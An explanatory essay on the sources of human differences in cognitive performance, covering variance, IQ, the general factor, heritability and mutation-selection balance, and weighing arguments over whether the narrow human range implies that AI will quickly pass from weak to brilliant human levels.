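# Why People Differ in Cognitive Performance, and What the Differences Can Show About Intelligence and AI Progress

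## The question and the ideas it depends on

Cognitive performance is how well someone does at tasks that require reasoning, learning, memory or problem-solving. People differ in it a great deal, although their brains have much the same design. *The range of human intelligence*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes human brains as "nearly identical" compared with the brains of other animals or other possible brains.

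Scores on the William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition, a six-hour exam that the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs for undergraduates in the United States, Canada and Mexico, illustrate how large the differences can be. According to the MAA's *2025 Putnam Announcement of Winners* (2026), 4,329 students took the exam in December 2025. The top score was 110 out of 120, and 1,712 students, or about 40%, scored 0. The MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026) gives an average of about 10 and a median of 2. A score of 31 was enough for the top tenth. These students had all chosen to take a very hard mathematics exam, so a random sample of adults would presumably have done worse.

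Differences in cognitive performance raise two questions. The first is whether they come from genes, practice, schooling, surroundings, or some mixture of these. The second is what we can learn from them about intelligence, such as whether it is one thing or many, and whether it is easy or hard to improve. Katja Grace of AI Impacts took up the second question in 2015 because it bears on how fast AI would pass through the human range, and argued that people would differ whatever intelligence is like. Both questions depend on a few ideas from statistics and psychology, several of which are easy to misunderstand.

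### Variance, standard deviation and correlation

Suppose that five people take a vocabulary test and an arithmetic test. The average score is 10 in vocabulary and 20 in arithmetic.

| Person | Vocabulary | Distance from average | Arithmetic | Distance from average | Product of the two distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7 | −3 | 18 | −2 | 6 |
| Ben | 9 | −1 | 14 | −6 | 6 |
| Cora | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
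| Dev | 11 | +1 | 26 | +6 | 6 |
| Eve | 13 | +3 | 22 | +2 | 6 |

The variance is the average of the squared distances from the mean. For vocabulary it is (9 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 9) / 5 = 4, and for arithmetic it is 16. The standard deviation (SD) is the square root of the variance, which is 2 for vocabulary and 4 for arithmetic. The SD is in the same units as the scores, but researchers often still use the variance because the variances of independent influences add up to the total variance, while their SDs do not add up to the total SD.

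A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It is the average product of the distances, here 24 / 5 = 4.8, divided by the product of the two SDs, here 2 × 4 = 8, which gives 0.6. A correlation of 1 means that the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 means that they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 means that the scores have no straight-line relation. The square of the correlation, here 0.36, is the share of the variance that the two tests have in common.

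If an examiner gave everybody another 50 marks in arithmetic, the variance, the SD and the correlation would not change. These statistics measure only how people differ from one another, so they can't show how much ability everyone shares.

### What an IQ score is

An IQ score ranks a person's performance against a reference population, typically people of the same age. Timmerman, De Bildt and Urban (2025) class it as a norm-referenced score in *The GRoNC*, a set of guidelines for test developers. The developer gives the test to a large sample, ranks the raw scores, and converts the ranks to scores that follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Because the scoring method produces the bell curve, the curve is not evidence of how ability itself is distributed.

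The IQ scale has no zero that stands for an absence of intelligence, so ratios between scores are meaningless. Someone with an IQ of 120 has done better than about 91% of people of the same age, but is not "20% more intelligent" than someone with an IQ of 100. If test developers had chosen an average of 500 and an SD of 100, the same performance would get a score of 633, which is 27% above average. Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, makes the same point about scores of 130 and 100, and adds that a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same as a rise from 133 to 136.

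Researchers do not fully agree on whether the steps on the IQ scale are equal. Haier calls IQ an interval scale, which would ordinarily mean equal steps, yet he also writes that the scores only estimate a relative rank order. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* (2018) argues that the scores are at best ordinal, meaning that they rank people without fixing the size of the gaps between them. The ordinal reading is safer here, and it implies that IQ cannot show how wide the human range is. Measuring that range requires tasks with units of their own, such as time taken or errors made.

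A zero on the Putnam means only that a student earned no marks on twelve very hard problems. On an easier exam, many of the 1,712 students would have scored well above the bottom, and the winners' scores would have been closer together at the top.

### The positive manifold and factor analysis

People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on all the others. Psychologists call this the positive manifold, and *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* (2019) describes it as one of the most replicated findings in psychology. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* (2026) pooled 47,231 correlations from 122 test batteries (sets of tests designed to go together) and found that the average correlations between cognitive abilities and mathematical skills were all positive, generally 0.3 or higher.

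This result was not statistically inevitable. People who are better with words could have tended to be worse with numbers, or the two abilities could have been unrelated. *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology* (2024) found that its four cognitive measures correlated with one another at 0.27 to 0.45, compared with 0.00 to 0.28 for its five personality traits.

Factor analysis summarises a table of correlations like these. In its simplest form, it treats each test score as the sum of two parts, one that depends on a single quantity common to all the tests and one specific to that test. A test's loading is the strength of its link to the common quantity. If this simple form is right, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings.

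Suppose vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.56, vocabulary and picture puzzles at 0.48, and arithmetic and picture puzzles at 0.42. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for the puzzles reproduce all three correlations, since 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance that is associated with the common quantity. The shares here are 64%, 49% and 36%, or about half on average.

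One factor can usually account for the correlations among three tests, because three loadings can match three positive correlations. A good fit is harder to get with eleven tests, where eleven loadings have to reproduce 55 correlations. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (2024) reports that human intelligence tests typically contain 11 to 17 measures, and that one factor consistently accounts for about half the variance. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021) gives a range of 40% to 60%. This factor is called the general factor, or *g*. Fuller models add narrower factors beneath it, such as verbal and spatial ability.

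Factor analysis can identify a factor without showing what it is. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares two cases. If readings from mediocre thermometers in many places are factor analyzed, the resulting factor is temperature, a real property that causes the readings. An economic index also combines many figures into one, but it does not make any company prosper. The same calculation can produce either kind of factor, and psychologists have long disagreed over which kind *g* is.

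### Heritability

Heritability is the share of the variance in a trait, in one population at one time, that is associated with genetic differences between people. IQ scores have an SD of 15 and so a variance of 225; if genetic differences were associated with 112.5 of that, heritability would be 0.5. Heritability has no meaning for an individual, as *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (Borsboom and colleagues, 2009) explains using height. A heritability of 80% does not mean that someone two metres tall owes 80% of that height to genes, and if an epidemic left only one survivor, height would have no heritability, because one person has no variance. Heritability can also change while everyone's genes stay the same. If homes and schools became more alike, and the non-genetic part of the IQ variance shrank from 112.5 to 37.5, heritability would rise to 0.75 (112.5 out of 150). For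 the same reason, a high heritability does not rule out that better schooling would raise everyone's performance.

### Three meanings of "a simple underlying structure"

Someone who suspects that intelligence has a simple underlying structure may have any of three claims in mind:

- **One varying ability.** People differ mainly along a single dimension, so that one number captures most of what separates them.
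- **Adjustable quantities.** Performance depends on a few amounts, such as the size of the brain or the speed of its signals, that evolution or an engineer could turn up.
- **A short design.** A full description of how the brain thinks would be brief.

None of the claims implies another, though they sound alike and are easy to confuse. Machines show this, because engineers know how they work.

If airliners of the same model differ only in how worn they are, wear accounts for nearly all the differences in their performance. Their design still takes many pages to describe, and removing wear can at best make an old aircraft perform like a new one. So one varying ability doesn't imply that the design is short, or that increasing some quantity would produce a machine better than the best existing one.

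Borsboom and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about design with a story about visitors from space who study cars. One team takes individual cars apart and finds a fuel system, a cooling system and a transmission. Another team compares thousands of cars from outside and concludes that they differ in "sportiness" and "luxuriousness". Both teams are right, but sportiness is not a part that a mechanic could find inside a car.

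Borsboom and colleagues also describe a simulation that makes the point with factor analysis. In 1997, Peter Molenaar and two co-authors created artificial people and gave each of them a different internal structure, with up to four factors governing how that person's scores rose and fell over time. When they analysed the differences *between* these people, a single general factor was enough to fit the data, even though the people did not share an internal structure. Arthur Jensen, one of the best-known defenders of *g*, accepted the distinction between how people differ and how one person's mind works. He wrote that *g* is not a mental process or an operating principle of the mind, and that nobody could have discovered it by studying one person.

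The existence of adjustable quantities does not guarantee the other two claims either. A buyer can make a computer more capable by paying for more memory, more storage or a faster processor. The computers will differ along three dimensions if buyers choose these amounts independently, and will not differ at all if every buyer makes the same choices. A processor's speed is a single number, but the processor may contain billions of transistors in an intricate arrangement.

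Something with a short design need not work better when it is made larger. A pair of scissors is just two blades and a pivot, and scissors twice the size are no better at cutting paper. A short design also need not produce a single dimension of difference. If many copies of one brief learning program were given independently chosen amounts of practice at chess and French, skill at one would not correlate with skill at the other unless practice at one helped with the other.

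The positive manifold is evidence about whether people vary mainly in one ability. How hard it would be to build or improve an intelligent machine is a question about design and adjustable quantities, so drawing conclusions about it from test scores requires a further argument.

### Explaining how people do a task, and explaining why they differ at it

Lee Cronbach, an American psychologist, described a related gap in a presidential address to his profession, *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (1957). He divided researchers into experimenters and correlators. Experimenters change the conditions of a task and observe the effect. They want to know how the mind works in general, and they count differences between people under the same conditions as error. Correlators study differences that already exist, including those that experimenters count as error.

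Van der Maas and colleagues use chess as an illustration. Suppose that hours of practice explained every difference in strength among the members of a chess club. Someone who knew those hours could predict who would win, but still wouldn't know how any of the members spots a threat or chooses a move. Conversely, a psychologist could have a perfect account of how people do arithmetic without knowing why some do it better than others.

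The two kinds of inquiry can give opposite answers. In a hypothetical case from Borsboom and colleagues, coffee makes each person more neurotic, yet the people who drink the most coffee are the least neurotic, perhaps because nervous people avoid it. A researcher who inferred coffee's effect on a person from the correlation across people would wrongly conclude that coffee makes a person less neurotic.

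Correlators ask what produces the spread in cognitive performance, while the question of what intelligence is like is much closer to those experimenters ask. Using the spread to answer the second question therefore means crossing from one discipline to the other. Cronbach thought this crossing was necessary and warned that, if the disciplines stayed separate, they could give "only wrong answers or no answers at all" on certain important problems. Sixty years later, van der Maas and colleagues found them still separate. They propose starting with a model of the process inside one person, such as the steps by which people multiply, and then adding an assumption about where people differ, such as in working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Such a model predicts a particular pattern of scores, which researchers can compare with the real one. Working backwards from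 the scores to the model is much harder, since quite different models may predict the same pattern.

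## The case that all humans fall within a narrow band

The best-known argument that people hardly differ in intelligence, compared with other possible minds, comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who writes about the risks of AI. His 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* describes two diagrams. The first shows how people ordinarily picture intelligence, as a line with the "village idiot" at the left end and Einstein at the right. The second starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, places the village idiot and Einstein almost at the same point a little further right, and continues far past any human.

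Yudkowsky thinks only the longer line is useful for thinking about AI. He calls the distance between the two people "tiny, in the space of brain designs". Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he considers any genetic differences between them "engine tweaks". He adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell them apart. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

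The philosopher Nick Bostrom adopted the longer line in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and used it to forecast how AI will develop. In a 2015 TED talk, he described AI taking many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee, and more still to reach the "village idiot". Then, "a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten", a physicist he uses as an example of genius.

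The full argument has four steps:

1. Mental machinery that needs many genes must be common to the whole species, because sexual reproduction would otherwise break it up.
2. People can therefore differ only in small adjustments to a design they all have.
3. Small differences in design take little work to cross.
4. An AI that reaches the level of a weak human thinker will therefore soon reach the level of the best.

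### Why everyone has the same complex machinery

Yudkowsky gives the biological reasoning in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). Suppose an organ needs six genes, and 10% of the population has each gene, independently of the others. The chance of having all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and a person who has them all passes on only about half of them to each child. Natural selection can do little to make these genes more common, because each is useless without the other five, and only one in 100,000 of its carriers has those.

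Few individuals would have all the genes for a complex organ by chance, even if each gene were common. In a chapter drafted for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) gives an example in which half the population has each of ten necessary genes, and only one individual in 1,024 has all ten. Complex organs therefore have to evolve gene by gene. A gene that is useful by itself spreads until nearly everyone has it, and only then does another gene that depends on it offer much advantage. By the time an organ needs dozens of genes, the whole species has some version of it. In Yudkowsky's example, one bird may have slightly smoother feathers than another, but both have wings.

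The fullest version of this reasoning is in an older paper, Tooby and Cosmides's *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990), which compares an organism to a car engine. A major change to almost any part of an engine will stop it unless other parts are changed to match. An engineer can redesign many parts at once, but random mutations almost never produce a matching set of changes. Human anatomy fits this account, since stomachs differ in size, shape and acidity but share the same basic design. Tooby and Cosmides see no reason to expect the brain to be different. They also point out that heritability studies miss this shared design. The number of legs people are born with, for example, has a heritability of about zero, even though genes specify it.

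One exception is that men and women differ in whole systems of organs, though both sexes carry nearly all the genes for both, and a gene on the Y chromosome switches between them. In principle, a switch could also select between two types of mind. Tooby and Cosmides expect this to be rare, because people who adapt to their circumstances will usually do better than people whose genes fix their type at conception.

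Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay also objected that a gene that depends on a second gene can spread when only 20% of the population has the second one, as long as it does no harm in everyone else. This is a fair correction for a pair of genes, but it makes little difference for a complex organ, which needs many genes. If six genes each had a frequency of 20%, someone with one of them would have only a 1 in 3,125 chance of having the other five.

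People can still differ in how much of something they have, or how well it works. Tooby and Cosmides expect such differences in nearly every mental trait, including verbal skill and memory. They compare the result to a population of identical brains, each with 10,000 microscopic lesions in random places and a few larger ones. This image is close to the broken parts explanation that Katja Grace later used against the narrow-band argument.

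Biology gives us strong reason to think that Einstein had no complex mental organ that other people lack. But this doesn't show that he was close to them on a scale that includes animals, because differences in amount can be large. Having the same parts doesn't show closeness either, since mice also have a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Saying that Einstein was close to other people and that mice are far from them requires some measure of distance.

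### Shulman's estimate

Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on the future of AI, suggested one in an online discussion in 2019. A mouse has about 75 million neurons and a human about 85 billion, which is 1,133 times as many. The standard deviation of human brain size is about 10% of the average. Shulman treats this as a proportion, so that going up by one SD means multiplying by 1.1. The number of SDs between a mouse and a human is then the number of times that 75 million must be multiplied by 1.1 to reach 85 billion:

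ln 1,133 / ln 1.1 = 7.03 / 0.0953 ≈ 74

Chimpanzee brains are about a third the size of human brains. One standard deviation (SD) in human brain size is about 10%, so the gap between the species is ln 3 / ln 1.1, or about 12 SD. If human brain size follows a bell curve, about 99.7% of people are within 3 SD of the average, a range of 6 SD.

The result depends heavily on treating the SD as a proportion. If each SD instead adds a fixed 8.5 billion neurons, the distances shrink:

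| Animal | Approximate neurons | SDs below the average human, as a proportion | SDs below the average human, as a fixed amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | 12 | 7 |
| Mouse | 75 million | 74 | 10 |

Measured in fixed amounts, the mouse and the chimpanzee are only about 3 SD apart, less than the spread among people. The blogger Scott Alexander had the same problem in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). He used the encephalization quotient, which relates brain size to body size and is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger than the gap between chimpanzees and humans as a ratio (a factor of 5, against 3), but smaller by subtraction (2 units, against 5).

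Shulman's choice is more sensible for comparing species, because if each SD were a fixed number of neurons, a creature with no neurons would be 10 SD below the average person, level with the mouse. But total neurons are only a rough guide to intelligence on either scale. Elephants have more neurons than humans, although most of theirs are in the cerebellum. *Neurons And Intelligence* (2019) gives figures of about 15 billion neurons in the cortex for humans and 5 billion for elephants.

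Neuron counts are a worse guide to differences between people. Shulman puts the correlation between neuron count and IQ at about 0.3, which would mean that neuron count accounts for only about 9% of the variance in IQ. This figure is presumably based on brain size. Counting neurons involves dissolving the brain, and Alexander writes in *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* that he knows of nobody who has checked whether people with higher IQs have more of them.

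If the correlation is right, people 3 SD above average in IQ have only about 0.9 SD more neurons than average. A defender of the narrow band could cite that as evidence that people are alike, but it also means that most of the difference between brilliant people and weak thinkers comes from factors other than the number of neurons, and Shulman's estimate doesn't measure those factors. Alexander suspects that most harmful mutations make a brain less efficient without making it smaller, in which case brain size understates how much people vary.

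### The hidden premise

A forecast also has to turn distance into time. Bostrom's book has an equation for this, which Grace sets out in *Superintelligence 6*, her 2014 summary of the relevant chapter:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If both stay constant, the system improves at a constant rate. On Shulman's scale, the 6 SD that contain nearly everyone are about a twelfth of the distance from a mouse to an average person. A project that took 24 years to get from the level of a mouse to that of an average person would therefore need about two years to cross the human range.

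Two years is fast, but longer than "a few moments". For AI to cross the human range faster, Bostrom's argument requires effort to rise or difficulty to fall. He expects effort to rise, because AI near the human level will attract investment and will eventually do much of the research itself. He also suggests that people may overlook progress below the human level, because every system there looks stupid to them. A commenter on Grace's summary points out that this would explain why people overestimate the difficulty of improving AI, but is no reason to think the difficulty is low.

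This case assumes that if two designs differ only slightly, getting from one to the other takes little work. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) describes the argument that AI will probably cross the human range "in a blink" because one can go from the least intelligent human to the sharpest "with imperceptible changes". She calls the argument "superficially plausible" before criticising it.

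Software shows how the premise can fail, because even a small change to a program can take a lot of work to find. Two versions of a program may differ by one character, yet one works and the other crashes. Anyone can break the working version with a keystroke, but a programmer may need a week to find and fix the error in the broken one.

Applying the premise to AI raises a further problem. Even if only a few tweaks separate a weak human thinker's brain from Einstein's, an AI system that performs like the weak thinker has a different design, and its next improvement may be easy or hard. Yudkowsky himself stresses how varied AI could be, writing in his 2006 draft that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia.

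The diagram also depends on the assumption that every mind can be ranked on a single line. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) rejects this assumption for AI and predicts that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks. Such an AI would surpass the best humans in different skills at different times, so there would be no single moment when it overtook Einstein.

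### What the argument establishes without the premise

The argument still gives good reason to doubt that the best human thinkers are anywhere near the limit of what is possible. Yudkowsky writes that human brains evolved for hunting and for arguing over who gets the meat, and that they need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers. He finds it amazing that Einstein could do physics with such a brain. If AI progress slows near the top of the human range, the explanation will have to be something other than the fact that the best human thinkers are at that level.

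Yudkowsky also uses the argument to separate *g* from the general intelligence that distinguishes people from other animals. In his 2006 draft he says *g* measures "millimeter height differences among a species of giants". The distinction holds however hard it is to build a mind, because *g* reflects only differences between people. Someone who hears "intelligence" and thinks of the gap between a professor and an average person will underestimate what a machine could do with more of whatever separates people from chimpanzees.

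### Small differences with large effects

Hofstadter's objection has some force if the scale is supposed to show what minds can achieve. Small differences in brain design might separate someone who can discover general relativity from someone who can't follow it. Bostrom himself attributes humans' dominance over other animals to a slightly expanded set of mental abilities. In a review that *Superintelligence 8* discusses, the computer scientist Ernest Davis replies that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had no such effect. If Bostrom and Davis are both right about the history, the size of a change in design is a poor guide to the size of its consequences.

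Yudkowsky argues that the differences look large only because people compare themselves with other people. Professors and chief executives may differ in academic ability, charm or musical talent, but these differences are small compared with the gap between any of them and a chimpanzee. This argument works for abilities such as language, which nearly all people have and chimpanzees mostly lack. It works less well for advanced mathematics. Many students who take the Putnam score 0, as a chimpanzee would, so on that test the top scorers are as far ahead of those students as they would be of a chimpanzee.

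Defenders of the narrow-band view can also accept that only a few tweaks separate an ordinary brain from Einstein's. A few tweaks to an AI might then produce an equally large improvement, and progress would be fast. But developers would still have to find the right tweaks, and they can't infer from the similarity of human brains how long that will take.

Alexander considered abandoning the idea of a narrow band after seeing Grace's evidence that chess programs took decades to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. He imagined a scale on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. At a steady pace, a project that reached chimpanzee level in five years would need another 45 to reach Einstein's. But Alexander saw that a wide human range could also suggest fast progress. If evolution raised intelligence that far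 so quickly, intelligence must be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, much as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding hydrogen.

An AI could cross the human range quickly even if that range isn't narrow. Alexander explained sudden takeoff in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) with a made-up scale that put rats at 10, the village idiot at 60 and Einstein at 200, so most of the distance lay within the human range. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. With high enough returns, it could cross even a wide human range quickly, but it could spend years in a narrow one if returns were low.

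## The case that people would differ whatever intelligence is like

Grace accepts that human brains are very similar, but denies that this makes a brilliant mind easy to build once someone has built a weak one. The smartest people may just be "better instantiations of the same design" as everyone else, meaning better copies of it.

Her argument has three premises. The first is that someone who performs better may just be a better copy of the same design. The second is that mutations keep damaging the copies, and natural selection never removes all the damage. The third is that the amount of damage does not depend on how hard the design is to improve. If all three are true, people would differ whether intelligence is easy or hard to improve, so their differences are only weak evidence about which it is.

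### Better copies and better designs

Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look almost the same. Some can reach a few hundred miles per hour, while others barely crawl. A motor enthusiast is building her own car, which is still slower than any in the yard. Since the rocket cars are so similar, she expects that once her car reaches two miles per hour, it will soon be as fast as the best of them.

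She is wrong, because the slowest car in the yard is a rocket car with a broken fuel tank. Nearly all the work of designing a fast car has already gone into it, so a mechanic only has to repair the tank. The enthusiast's car has no rocket to repair, and Grace puts the difference at "an afternoon of tinkering vs. two centuries".

Dead people are a more extreme case. A dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, and AI surpassed the dead long ago, but it did not then quickly surpass the living. A commenter objected that a dead brain lacks electrical activity, which matters most. Grace agreed, and replied that the brains of weak and strong thinkers must also differ in important ways that their overall structure doesn't reveal.

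The commenter also asked whether computers might quickly become better copies of a design they already have. Grace doubts it, because the most advanced AI is by definition the best anyone has built, and it would be strange for developers to have a good design but only broken copies of it. This is reasonable, but there are exceptions. A programming error or too little training can hold back a good design without its developers knowing, and fixing the fault would then produce a sudden jump. We can't infer how often this happens in software from the spread among people.

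Matthew Barnett gives a similar thought experiment in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* (2019). He imagines 100 identical machines that make widgets, and breaks a different random part in each. Some machines stop. Others slow down or fail now and then, and a few carry on as before because the broken part didn't matter. An observer would see a wide range of output from machines with the same blueprint, but could learn nothing from that range about how to design a faster machine.

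Barnett applies this to learning ability, which he distinguishes from competence, or what someone can already do. On his account, someone who can't learn calculus after trying as hard as possible has a broken part. He expects that people with no broken parts would be extremely similar in learning ability, but thinks hardly any such people exist.

### Why the broken parts don't disappear

People still carry harmful mutations largely because new ones keep arising. Otherwise, natural selection would by now have removed most of them. *The Effect of Paternal Age on Offspring Intelligence and Personality* (Arslan, Penke and colleagues, 2014) cites estimates that a child has about 63 new mutations on average, of which about two are harmful. Mutations are random, and a random change to an intricate system is much more likely to damage it than to improve it. Intelligence probably depends on many genes,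 so mutations in many different places could impair it.

AI Impacts adds that if new mutations lower intelligence, selection must be removing them, because otherwise they would have built up over the generations until little intelligence was left. Selection can only remove a mutation if its carriers leave fewer descendants than other people. So if mutations have a significant effect on intelligence, people must differ in it by enough to affect how many descendants they leave.

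The damage settles at a level where new mutations arrive as fast as selection removes old ones, which geneticists call mutation-selection balance. LibreTexts' *The Interaction of Selection, Mutation, and Migration*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives this level for a single gene. Everyone has two copies of the gene, one from each parent. The derivation uses four quantities:

- q is the frequency of the harmful variant, meaning the share of all copies of the gene that are harmful.
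- μ is the mutation rate, meaning the chance that a working copy turns into a harmful one in a single generation.
- s is the fitness cost of having two harmful copies. If s is 0.05, people with two harmful copies leave 5% fewer offspring.
- h is the fraction of that cost that falls on someone with only one harmful copy, so hs is the cost to such a person.

As long as the variant is rare, nearly all copies are working ones, and mutation raises q by about μ in each generation. Nearly everyone who has the variant also has a working copy, so they pay the cost hs, and selection lowers q by about hs × q. At balance the two changes are equal:

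μ = hs × q, so q = μ / (hs)

The frequency returns to this level after a disturbance, because selection removes more copies than mutation adds when the frequency is above the level, and fewer when it is below. If hs is 0.01, the distance from the level halves about every 69 generations.

The formula does not work for a variant that is completely harmless in a single copy, because then hs is zero. Selection acts only on people with two copies, who are a fraction q² of the population, so at balance μ = s × q², and q is the square root of μ / s. Such variants can become much more common. If the mutation rate is 0.00001 and having two copies reduces fitness by 1%, the frequency would be about 3%, compared with 0.1% if a single copy reduced fitness by the same amount. LibreTexts notes that few variants are likely to be completely harmless in a single copy.

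### A worked example

Suppose 2,000 genes affect intelligence, the mutation rate μ is 0.00001 for each of them, and hs is 0.01. The mutation rate is typical for a gene, according to LibreTexts, but the other two figures are only for illustration. Each harmful variant settles at a frequency of 0.00001 / 0.01 = 0.001. Everyone has two copies of each gene, or 4,000 copies in all, so the average person carries 4,000 × 0.001 = 4 harmful variants.

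Maxwell's *Fitness, Mutational Load, and Eugenics* recounts a comparison by the geneticist Hermann Muller that gives the same answer by another route. If a delivery company buys two trucks a year and each lasts three years, its fleet will settle at six trucks. In the example, the average child gets 4,000 × 0.00001 = 0.04 new harmful variants. A variant whose carriers have 1% fewer offspring lasts about 100 generations on average, so the number of harmful variants per person settles at 0.04 × 100, which is again 4.

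Some people carry more variants than others by chance. If people inherit each variant independently of the others, the variance of the number they carry equals the average of 4, so the SD is 2. About 2% of people carry none, and about 5% carry eight or more. If each variant lowers IQ by 2 points, the resulting differences in IQ have an SD of 4 points and a variance of 16, which is about 7% of the total IQ variance of 225.

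With n for the number of genes and a for the IQ points that each variant costs, the general formula is:

variance in IQ = 2 × n × μ × a² / (hs)

This formula has no term for how hard the intact design is to improve. A small change to an undamaged brain might double its abilities, or a thousand years of research might find no improvement. The same five quantities would give a variance of 16 points in either case.

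For the explanation to account for half of the IQ variance in this example, each variant would have to lower IQ by 5.3 points, or 14,000 genes would have to affect intelligence, or selection would have to be seven times weaker. Humans have a little over 20,000 genes that code for proteins, so 14,000 would be most of them. However, people do carry many variants that severely disrupt a gene. LibreTexts reports an average of 144 per person in a Dutch sample of 769 people, though not all of these need be harmful.

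It is also unclear how a variant's effect on fitness relates to its effect on IQ. Maxwell points out that how much a variant reduces fitness depends on the environment. Type 1 diabetes was once deadly in childhood, and is now much less of an obstacle to having children. A variant could also reduce fertility without affecting IQ. The 1% and the 2 points in the example are therefore separate assumptions.

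If differences in IQ came from many small defects, even the best thinkers would fall well short of the intact design. In the example, someone with no defects would be 8 points above average, or 2 SD if we count only the variation that comes from defects. In general, the distance in SDs is the square root of the average number of defects, so with an average of 100 it would be 10 SD, and in practice nobody would have an intact brain. The biologist David Houle mentioned a number of that order in a discussion in *The Nature of Intelligence* (eds. Bock, Goode and Webb, 2000). The calculation assumes that the losses simply add up, which may not be true over such a long distance.

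### How much a wide spread can change a forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks intelligence is equally likely to be easy or hard to improve. She thinks the probability of a wide spread in people's cognitive performance is 0.95 if it is easy and 0.90 if it is hard. If she then observes a wide spread, by Bayes' rule she should multiply her odds that improvement is easy by 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. This raises her probability that improvement is easy from 50% to about 51%.

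She might have reached those figures by starting with, say, a 0.9 chance that harmful mutations alone would produce a wide spread, however hard improvement is. In the remaining cases, she would expect something else to produce a wide spread half the time if improvement is easy, and never if it is hard. The total chance of a wide spread is then 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.95 if improvement is easy, and 0.90 if it is hard.

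This breakdown limits how much she can learn. If mutations alone would produce a wide spread with probability m, the chance of a wide spread is at least m even when improvement is hard, and at most 1 when improvement is easy. The ratio of the second chance to the first is therefore at most 1 / m.

| Chance that mutations alone would suffice | Largest possible ratio | Highest probability of "easy", starting from 50% |
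|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 53% |

AI Impacts makes the same point when it says conclusions from human variation are limited "by the extent of our possible surprise". A narrow spread would have surprised the forecaster more, and she would have learned more from it. Its probability was 0.05 if improvement is easy and 0.10 if it is hard, so her probability that improvement is easy would have fallen from 50% to 33%.

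Grace does not give a figure for m, but thinks it "shouldn't be very low" for someone who knows nothing more about where the variation comes from. That is enough to defeat the claim that similar brains and a wide spread make fast progress likely, but it does not fully support her statement that the spread "cannot tell us" how hard intelligence is to improve. If m is 0.5, the spread could still move a forecaster from 50% to 67%, a modest but not negligible change.

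### Whether the harm from mutations depends on the design

Grace concedes that the argument would be weaker if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent person. This could happen if intelligence depends on a quantity that can go up as easily as down. Suppose slowing nerve signals by 1% lowers IQ by 2 points, and speeding them up by 1% raises it by 2. The damage from mutations would then show how much an engineer could gain by making the opposite change.

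In that case, the spread would be wider if improvement were easier. In the worked example, raising the harm per variant from 2 points to 4 doubles the SD from 4 points to 8. If selection also became twice as strong, people would carry half as many variants, but the SD would still be about 5.7 points, higher than the original 4.

But a mutation can also do great harm because the parts of a system depend closely on one another, as in Tooby and Cosmides's car engine, and such a system is hard to improve. So if each mutation does great harm, the brain could be either easy or hard to improve, depending on how it works.

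The number of genes raises a similar problem. A more intricate design has more parts that can break, which widens the spread, and it is presumably also harder to improve. So Grace's third premise is too strong, since the difficulty of the design may affect the spread through the number of genes or the harm from each mutation. But these effects could oppose each other, and someone who doesn't know which is larger can't conclude much from a wide spread.

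### The gap between mice and people

Scott Alexander raises another objection in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. He usually likes explanations based on harmful mutations, but thinks this one leaves too much unexplained. He asks whether an average person is still much further from a mouse than from Einstein, even if mutations account for the differences among people. If so, the case for a narrow human range still stands.

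Grace uses broken parts to explain why people differ from each other, but they can't explain the distance from mice to people. In a reply to a commenter, she suggests that the distance from the best chimpanzee to the best human comes from improvements to the design, whereas people differ because of departures from it. To predict how long AI will take to cross the human range, a forecaster has to measure that range in design work. If all the differences between people came from damage, the village idiot and Einstein would have the same design, so no design work would separate them. But an AI doesn't start with a damaged copy of Einstein's brain, so it could still need a great deal of design work to cover the same gap.

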